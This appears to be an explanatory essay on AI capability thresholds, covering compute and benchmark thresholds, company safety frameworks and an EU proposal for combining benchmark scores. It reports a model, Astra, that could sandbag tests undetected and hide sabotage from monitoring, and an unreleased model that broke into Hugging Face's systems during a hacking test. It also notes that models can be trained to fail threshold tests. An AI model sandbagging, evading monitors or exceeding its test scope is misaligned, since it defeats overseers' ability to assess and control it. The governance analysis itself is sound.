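# Setting and Revising AI Capability Thresholds with Benchmarks, and Who Should Govern Them

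## What is a capability threshold, and why tie it to a benchmark?

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers stronger safeguards, closer scrutiny or a halt. For instance, a company might decide that once a model can guide someone with no biology training through making a dangerous pathogen, it will release the model only with tight access limits and monitoring. The term comes from the governance of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models about as capable as the best that exist. It spread in 2023 and 2024, when large developers began publishing safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company looks for, its thresholds and how it will respond when a model crosses one.

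A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI models. In SWE-bench, for example, models must fix real software problems. Tying a threshold to a benchmark means replacing a phrase such as "substantially helps a novice" with a score on a named test. Drink-driving laws work in a similar way. Legislators care about crashes, but a police officer at the roadside can measure only the alcohol in a driver's breath, so the law sets a limit on that.

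Thresholds became an international commitment at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK Government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared risk thresholds. The company pledge was voluntary, and signatories could define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Most chose capabilities, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body.

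### From a limit on risk to a decision

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone judges acceptable. Other dangerous industries have had them for decades. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses both examples as models and sketches what an AI threshold might look like, in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

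Their proposal links such a limit to a release decision. First, someone, ideally a regulator, sets the limit. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the pathways from what an AI model can do, through events such as a terrorist group acquiring a weapon, to deaths or economic damage. They use the risk model to work out the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit, which becomes the capability threshold, and the safeguards that would bring risk back under the limit. After that, evaluators routinely test new models, and if a model has reached the threshold, the company adds the safeguards or does not release it.

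Koessler and colleagues think it would be better to compare estimated risk with the limit directly, as an aircraft maker would, if the estimates were good enough. A risk threshold is defined in terms of harm, so it can't target a capability that turns out to be harmless. Measuring risk in expected deaths or dollars also puts cyberattacks and biological weapons on the same scale, whereas capability thresholds written separately for each may allow very different amounts of risk. And fixing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see the estimate first and then decide it is acceptable. In 2024, companies that set capability thresholds without using risk thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to catastrophe and paid little attention to how likely that was. Capability thresholds set this way can be too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society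 may have defences.

AI risk estimates are very unreliable because there are few past incidents to learn from and the worst outcomes are rare. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might want to attack and what is vulnerable. A company that must stay below a risk limit also has a motive to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty gives it room to do so. The compromise is to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

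Setting a capability threshold partly moves the unreliable risk estimate to an earlier stage. Nobody can say exactly which level of ability adds too much danger without knowing how much a model adds. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and want risk estimates to inform where the threshold is set, but not determine it. A threshold still helps because people can debate the estimate before a product launch depends on it, and a second laboratory can repeat the test.

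### Why the law began with training compute

Governments started with compute thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These measure potential harm less directly than capability thresholds do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, imposed reporting duties above 10²⁶ operations, and the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. An Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, so reaching 10²⁶ in a week would take roughly half a million of them.

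A major advantage of compute thresholds is that they can apply before a model exists to be tested. A developer can calculate training compute from the planned design and the amount of data, so duties such as protecting the model from theft can start with training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that the figure costs little to calculate and that a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute thresholds are also hard to evade because, with a given training method, using less compute produces a weaker model. A developer could evade a benchmark threshold by training a model to do badly on the test while leaving the underlying ability intact. Small firms mostly avoid the burden of compute thresholds, because a training run of 10²⁵ operations cost around $7 million at 2024 prices and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

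However, compute is only an indirect measure of risk. More compute tends to mean better prediction of text, better prediction tends to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk. These relationships are all loose, and developments in AI have weakened the one between compute and ability in several ways.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Over three years that compounds to a factor of between 8 and about 200, so a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of that period would be much more capable than one trained with the same compute at the start. This average rate may be misleading for smaller training runs, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations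 whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If that is right, developers working far below the threshold gained less than the average rate implies, and the threshold has weakened more slowly in the range that matters most for evasion.

Training after the initial run also adds ability. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but still beat it at coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reasoning training, a stage that follows initial training. In its rough illustration, $2 million of reasoning training on top of $20 million of initial training matched what had previously taken $200 million. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only the compute used in initial training, and had doubted that later enhancements would let a model match others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. A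 tenfold saving is one order of magnitude, which casts doubt on that expectation but doesn't quite refute it. Epoch AI also expected training runs to start growing again once developers had learned to apply the new methods at full scale.

A model can even gain abilities after training ends. If it makes many attempts at a problem or reasons for longer before answering, it can do more than its quick answers suggest. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, illustrates this with an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ when the model uses more compute at run time. None of the compute regimes that Ansari compares imposes any duty on run-time compute.

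As *The Closing Window* (2026) states, a compute threshold protects people only if models trained below it remain harmless, and all of this makes that condition less likely to hold. The threshold also covers a growing number of models, because training compute for the largest has grown about fivefold a year. An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the EU law, cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. It is unclear whether the threshold should be lowered or raised. Lowering it would keep it tied to the same level of ability, while raising it would exempt the small firms and universities that cheaper computing brings into range. Raising it would also make sense if models trained with that much compute turned out to pose little danger.

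The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), concludes that hard-coded compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". That seems right if compute is the sole basis for safeguards, and Heim and Koessler would not dispute it. They defend compute as a first filter, an easy way to choose which models need a proper examination. Ansari, writing two years later and much more worried about run-time ability, still supports using compute for that purpose.

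### What a benchmark adds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the most realistic form of examination as a simulation of the threat. Novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the steps of a biological attack, half of them with access to the model, and the difference in success rates between the two groups is the model's uplift. Such studies are so expensive that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model. A benchmark runs quickly and at low cost on any number of models, and anyone can compare its score with a threshold set in advance.

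Competition is another reason to tie thresholds to a benchmark. Companies often judge their own thresholds with private tests, so outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed one. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that this invites a race to the bottom, since a firm with a vaguer trigger can release sooner while claiming the same standard of safety, and its rivals feel pressure to follow. With a shared test and a published pass mark, outsiders could see which firms were laxer.

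A benchmark score is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Many cyber benchmarks consist of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string of text, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that these reflect only limited aspects of a real attack. A biology quiz does not measure how hard it is to get materials and a laboratory. Scores also depend on how each developer sets up the test. A benchmark's convenience therefore justifies using it only if it tracks the ability in question.

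### Absolute, relative and rate-based lines

Even with a good test in hand, there are different ways to draw a line on it.

An absolute threshold marks the point at which a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as breaking into a defended company network without human help. It does not change when other developers make progress. Setting it requires a theory of how harm would occur, which experts can get wrong. For instance, they might assume that attackers mainly lack one skill, when the model helps them in a way nobody tested.

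A relative threshold compares a model with other models. The EU's legal definition of "high-impact capabilities", for example, refers to the most advanced models. Setting such a threshold requires no theory of harm, and it rises automatically as the leading models improve. But it doesn't measure danger. The leading models would meet it even if all of them were harmless, and if they had become dangerous two years ago, a model that has only now reached the level they had then would fall below it. Developers also use relative comparisons more cautiously, checking whether a new model scores consistently below an older one that they have already judged safe. If the reference model never changes, the comparison works much more like an absolute threshold.

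A rate-based threshold concerns the speed of AI progress. Anterola and colleagues propose one for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it by causing progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Defences and oversight could fall behind at that speed, whatever level of ability has been reached. The trend must come from a fixed past period. If analysts kept recalculating it, steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and progress might never measure as five times faster.

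### What "adaptive" can mean

Proposals for "adaptive" thresholds can mean any of three changes, and they differ a good deal in what is at stake.

The mildest change is to replace the test questions. When questions leak into training data, or models get nearly all of them right (saturation), testers write new ones meant to measure the same ability at the same standard. If the new questions do so, a model that would have crossed the old threshold also crosses the new one, and companies' duties stay the same.

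The threshold can also change while the test stays the same. A regulator might raise the permitted score because hospitals and power grids have become harder to attack, or lower it because criminals have found new uses for the same ability. Heim and Koessler distinguish two ways to change a compute threshold, which also apply to benchmarks. An official can revise a fixed number periodically, or a formula can adjust it automatically, for example by keeping it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing model. A formula is quicker and harder to influence by lobbying. But it changes the threshold whether or not the danger has changed, so they would let regulators override it.

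The most drastic change is to replace the whole measure, for example by using benchmark scores instead of compute, or a test on a simulated network instead of a quiz. The old and new results may then have no common scale, so someone has to decide which score on the new test corresponds to the old threshold. That decision can loosen or tighten the rules considerably while appearing to be a routine update.

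### What a test can settle

Scientists can measure whether novices with a model complete more of a laboratory protocol than novices without it, and estimate the margin of error, but how much extra success to tolerate is a value judgement. It depends on how people weigh the model's benefits to medicine, what they would pay for safeguards, and how cautious they want to be when evidence is limited. Such judgements can differ widely, even in established industries. For accidents that kill a thousand people, Koessler and colleagues report limits ranging from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Differences in what each regulator counts presumably explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

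In practice the two questions overlap, because laboratories make judgements about values as part of their testing method. An evaluator who has failed to get a dangerous result out of a model must decide how much longer to keep trying, and the answer depends on which mistake would be worse. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may send too many models for deeper testing rather than too few, because missing a harmful ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

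Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to decide how much risk is acceptable, but observe that companies now decide this implicitly each time they release a model. Often the same company also runs the test. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford, warns that this conflict of interest may lead a company to underestimate a risk, intentionally or not, and so stay below the threshold.

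## Who sets the thresholds now, and how well has that worked?

For now, AI companies mostly set their own capability thresholds. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve published safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the best-known developers and from smaller ones such as Naver, Cohere and G42. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, eight give conditions for halting development, and all twelve include some way of holding the company to its policy.

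The table below paraphrases the thresholds of three leading developers. It uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** | None | *High:* automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically. *Critical:* does this unaided against many hardened critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
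| **Biology** | *Lower:* significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon. *Upper:* replaces the rare specialist a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | *High:* helps novices create known threats. *Critical:* helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Gives actors with low or medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale |
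| **AI research** | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | *High:* as useful as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. *Critical:* fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Speeds up AI progress substantially, or can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI |

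These thresholds all describe abilities in words rather than as benchmark scores, and company staff decide whether test results show that a model has the ability described. Anthropic states that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle the question.

The thresholds are also hard to compare. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's upper biological threshold uses a world with the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. In AI research, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace and OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold speed-up. The doubling would probably come well before the fivefold speed-up, so Anthropic might declare its threshold crossed while OpenAI was still some way from Critical. In cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's thresholds concern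 what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns how much extra harm would result, so the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. They still think these two thresholds describe roughly the same danger and that companies could agree on a common version. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity has no counterpart at the other two companies.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

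METR's count shows which elements the frameworks include, but not how much they would constrain a company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI tried to measure that. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

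Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low marks are partly to be expected when a field a few years old is judged by standards from industries with decades of practice. They also graded documents, so a company that behaves better than its policy requires gets no credit for it, and some of the scoring was subjective. But they calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%. At least one competitor has already put each of those practices in writing, so it is hard to argue that they are impractical.

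The breakdown suggests that governance, meaning who decides and who checks them, is merely neglected, while risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, is hard. On governance, the best practices combined would earn 75%, but the median company scored 20%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying others. Seven of the twelve got nothing for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero. On risk analysis, even the combined best practices reached only 39%, so copying the leaders won't be enough. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" without attaching a measurable condition.

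Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often avoid firm commitments where a threshold would matter most. Many write that they "may consider" pausing development, or that they will act "as appropriate", and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. They promise to develop safeguards for dangerous models later instead of specifying them now. An outsider would struggle to predict from such a framework what the company will do when a model crosses a threshold, or to show afterwards that it broke its commitments.

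### How companies have moved their own thresholds

Anthropic's top score was for a policy that it replaced two months later. Its first policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company would pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

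Anthropic never finished setting a cybersecurity threshold under this system. In version 2.2, from May 2025, it described the abilities that worried it, such as automating sophisticated destructive attacks, but said that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". In version 3.0, from February 2026, it dropped the category. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic continued to test models for these abilities, but no longer had any policy commitment to act on the results. The July version still has no cyber threshold.

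Version 3.0 also changed what crossing the remaining thresholds means. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt at each threshold, and separately lists what it plans to do itself. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide list on its own. It argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

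The new policy keeps some constraints. Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, must both approve if it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals already pose. The policy may well be a more honest forecast of what Anthropic would do under pressure, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to, because the promise to pause now depends on the company's view of its competitors.

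Even a threshold that stays in the policy can be hard to apply. In an April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety), Anthropic called its lower biological threshold hard to judge. This uncertainty may do little harm in practice, since Anthropic has promised to maintain the corresponding safeguards anyway. It would matter far more if a regulator had to prove that a reluctant company's model had crossed the threshold.

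OpenAI had made its own rules depend on competitors a year earlier, in April 2025. It had previously said that it would not release a model posing more than "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revised framework, OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the overall risk had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions would make it harder to loosen the rules quietly, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

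Google DeepMind, by contrast, has strengthened its Frontier Safety Framework, at least on paper. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added a new type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement, partly because of these levels and a higher security standard. But it called the new governance section thin and noted that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

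### Two models in April 2026

In April 2026, two companies with very different written rules each had a model with strong hacking abilities, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the rules mattered.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cybersecurity, which triggered requirements in the framework it had published a year earlier. Before releasing the model, the company needed tested safeguards against misuse and strong security controls against theft of the model. It also needed protections against the model acting on its own in harmful ways before staff could use it widely. Anyone could read these requirements in advance and ask OpenAI whether it had met each one.

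Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was stronger, and was the first model to beat a small simulated company network run by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic had no written cyber threshold for it to cross, because the company had deleted its unfinished one in February. Anthropic still withheld the model from the general public, citing its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

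So the company without a threshold responded more restrictively than OpenAI's threshold required, since OpenAI's rule for the High level allows a general release once safeguards are in place. The first company had safeguards despite having no threshold, so ranking the two companies' caution by counting their thresholds would have given the wrong result in this case.

It doesn't follow that thresholds are unnecessary. Anthropic's leaders chose to restrict Mythos Preview, and they could have chosen otherwise without breaking the company's policy. Nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted the decision from that policy. The policy also has no criteria for widening access later, and it doesn't cover what Anthropic would do if a rival released a similar model to everyone. We also can't tell how OpenAI would have treated Mythos Preview or how Anthropic would have treated GPT-5.5, because there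 is only one case from each company and one model is more capable than the other.

### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards that a model at the Critical level would need. Instead, OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified them.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Its staff had reached that conclusion only the night before, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of its hacking skills. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin,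 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Some Astra training continued under the new controls, but a significant number of other jobs stayed paused.

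The large run restarted on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, with tighter limits on access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise is debatable. It made a real sacrifice by slowing down, and it specified safeguards before release. But it did not stop all work on Astra, and it wrote the standard for a Critical model when it already had a model it wanted to release. It then decided for itself that it had met the standard. The *Safety overview* (2026) published with the release reported that when testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI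 pointed out that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. A more cautious body might have asked for more time based on the same findings.

It is also hard to say how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI cites the Hugging Face breach alongside the Critical assessment, and a company whose model had just attacked a real business would have had reason to pause regardless of its framework. The breach also exposed a weakness in relying on capability ratings. Safeguards that depend on a rating come too late if the company rates the model too low, and a model can do damage during the tests meant to rate it.

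OpenAI based its rating of Astra on several tests together, which matters for any plan to tie thresholds to benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor on these, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both. A pass mark on the original benchmark would have shown that Astra was very capable, but not how far past the threshold it was, because it had already reached the maximum score.

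Meanwhile, OpenAI began rewriting the framework as its models approached thresholds that had been mostly hypothetical in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company said it wanted an approach that covers training as well as release. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was describing separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. These changes are sensible, and the reviews would help with models whose abilities the company has underestimated. Still, a company that rewrites a rule just as the rule begins to constrain it invites suspicion, even when the announced changes are stricter. It did not help that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which applies the framework, in July. OpenAI disputes that report,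 according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### The case for leaving thresholds to companies

Companies have the best access to their models. They can test a model during training, without its safeguards and with the staff who know it best, and they see worrying results before anyone else. With Astra, for example, OpenAI acted on its first warning within a day, weeks before release. An outside regulator would have needed unusually close access to do the same.

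Companies can also revise their thresholds quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, a pace no legislature could match. This speed matters because the leading models advance quickly. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical about seven months later, on September 1. But the same freedom let Anthropic drop its cyber category without resolving the question it had deferred.

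There is also a case for voluntary frameworks because nobody knew in 2023 how to write a good threshold. A law from that year would probably have fixed some poor guesses in place, whereas voluntary frameworks let companies try different approaches and borrow what worked. OpenAI says its reports on capabilities and safeguards have a parallel in Anthropic's policy, and it credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Lawmakers also drew on the frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU.

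This last argument was a good reason to let companies experiment when models posed little danger, but it is less persuasive now that OpenAI has released a model at the highest level of its own scale. Companies still have better access and speed, but these advantages are mainly reasons for them to run tests and raise alarms. These advantages do not justify letting companies also decide how much risk the public must accept.

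### Self-interest and the pull of the laxest rival

Critics first point to the companies' self-interest. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, normally make the final decision. These people may be sincere, but their companies lose money and ground to competitors when a model is late. Anthropic's policy provides for independent outside review, but guarantees it only when a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public risk report, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

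Private tests make this harder to correct and contribute to the race to the bottom that Anterola and colleagues warn about. Stelling and colleagues add that if companies measure their own risk against their competitors', they could all lower their standards while each says it is no worse than the rest.

The evidence for such a race to the bottom is mixed so far. Companies have weakened their written promises, and both OpenAI and Anthropic cited competitors' behaviour as a reason. Their conduct in 2026 looks better. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview though no rule required it, and OpenAI delayed Astra while rivals were free to continue. But outsiders know about these decisions mostly because the companies chose to publicise them, and a release that went ahead despite private doubts would be much harder to see. Neither delay shows what would happen if caution meant losing a company's position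 for a year instead of a few weeks. Anthropic says it rewrote its policy to prepare for that situation.

The companies accept much of this criticism. Google DeepMind has written that its framework will protect society only if other organisations provide similar protection, as Anterola and colleagues note. Anthropic goes further and says the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Those third parties would decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the argument is good enough.

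## How can many benchmarks be combined into one threshold?

If one body set thresholds for every developer, it would need a measure that works on all their models. A single benchmark is a weak measure because models can reach its ceiling quickly, as Astra did on ExploitBench, and a developer could stay below the threshold by making its model do badly on just one test. A combination of benchmarks covers more skills and is harder to cheat, but someone has to decide how much each benchmark counts and how to compare models tested on different benchmarks.

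### The Joint Research Centre proposal

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of systemic-risk models. A model can qualify as one by having high-impact capabilities, which "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The Act calls for appropriate technical tools to assess this but doesn't specify a test.

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, by three outside experts (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). They suggest running each model on a set of existing benchmarks, combining the results into one score, and comparing that score with a reference model's. The proposal does not bind the Commission.

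They start with criteria for choosing benchmarks. A benchmark should be generally accepted by researchers, which might be shown by more than 100 citations or by companies using it in their comparisons. It should test general ability, or a skill that the other chosen benchmarks don't test. Its questions should be public if developers are to test their own models, though a regulator could keep some hidden as a check. Running it should take no more than about $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's time. It must not be saturated, which they define as the three best models all scoring within one percentage point of the maximum.

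The proposal combines six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a mathematics test, and HumanEval consists of short programming problems. SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench test longer work in software and machine learning, and the basket includes only a subset of each because they are expensive to run. The worked example covers 33 models but only the first four benchmarks. The proposal acknowledges that HumanEval may already have broken the saturation rule by May 2025.

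Hobbhahn and colleagues first standardise each benchmark by subtracting the average result across the 33 models and dividing by how widely the results vary. Otherwise a benchmark with a wide spread would dominate the total. They then use principal component analysis, which treats each model as a point on a graph with one axis per benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the points form a long, thin cloud. The analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along that direction is its score, which they interpret as general capability. This score accounts for 69% of the variation in their data, so it misses almost a third of it.

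With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the calculation comes down to one line:

score = 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond − 5.25

The benchmarks contribute almost equally to the underlying direction, at 23% to 26% each. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because results on it vary least, so each percentage point counts for more. Subtracting 5.25 puts an average model at zero.

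The reference model's score becomes the threshold. In the example, the reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. The table shows the calculation for the November 2024 version of Mistral Large.

| Benchmark | Result | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.697 | 2.60 | 1.812 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.419 | 3.27 | 1.370 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.556 | 2.30 | 1.279 |
| HumanEval | 0.866 | 1.98 | 1.715 |
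| Sum minus 5.25 | | | 0.926 |

With unrounded multipliers, Mistral Large scores 0.942, just short of the threshold. Nine of the 33 models reach it, including GPT-4o. A regulator would have to publish the unrounded multipliers, because rounding them lowers GPT-4o's score to 0.977, below the threshold.

### How stable is the result?

Hobbhahn and colleagues measured how much the ranking of models changes when the data change. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Adding random errors of about 2.5 percentage points to every result gave a tau of 0.97 between the old and new rankings, and errors of 5 points gave 0.91. Removing any one benchmark gave 0.91 to 0.93, and removing two gave 0.80 to 0.88. When they kept only three randomly chosen models, tau still averaged 0.81. They call the analysis preliminary but consider the method robust enough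 for practical use.

That is good evidence about the ranking as a whole, which runs from Llama 2 to o3-mini. A regulator would care more about whether a model near the threshold stays on the same side of it. Errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark would typically move a model's score by about 0.13, and Mistral Large missed the threshold by only 0.05. It could have closed that gap by answering about four more of GPQA-diamond's 198 questions correctly. Repeated runs would help, as would a rule for models too close to the threshold to classify reliably.

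A faulty test setup can distort results far more than random error. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, ranked 31st out of 33 because it kept reaching its output limit before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues note this problem and present the table only as a proof of concept, but in a real system the same fault would have exempted a leading model.

The choice of reference model matters even more. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and say that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. With o1-preview as the reference, only two of the 33 models would have reached the threshold, instead of nine. Changing the formula has much less effect. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simplified formula that can weight the benchmarks equally, and a plain average of the four results puts the same nine models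 at or above GPT-4o.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a companion study on which models count as general-purpose, also found that the result depended more on the threshold than on how scores were combined. It combined the abilities of 15 models using three kinds of average, including one that heavily penalises a weak area. With all three averages, eight models pass at a threshold of 3.5 on the study's scale, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. The choice of average would matter more for models with very uneven abilities, which few of the 15 had. The choice of reference model is probably the most important decision in setting a threshold, more so than the choice of statistical method. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave it to the enforcement authority, to make on legal, policy and risk grounds.

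### Cheap tests first

Most models are nowhere near the frontier, so running the whole basket on all of them would waste money. The proposal therefore has three steps, with pass marks that are only illustrative:

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% is presumed not to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
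3. Models that pass both take the remaining benchmarks, including the expensive software tasks, and receive a combined score.

In the example, 14 of the 33 models would pass the first step. If models that fail either test in the second step are not tested further, 11 would remain, including all nine that reach GPT-4o's score. So two thirds of the models would not have needed the full set of tests, without the filter missing any that the formula would have flagged.

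Testing in steps would work less well for a model with uneven abilities. A model that programs very well but has poor general knowledge would be excluded at the first step, before anyone had tested its programming. DeepSeek-R1 would also have been excluded there because of its faulty score of 50%. A developer that wanted to avoid the rules would again need to fail only one test, which partly defeats the purpose of using several. The proposal includes some measures against such gaming.

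### The formula runs out of room

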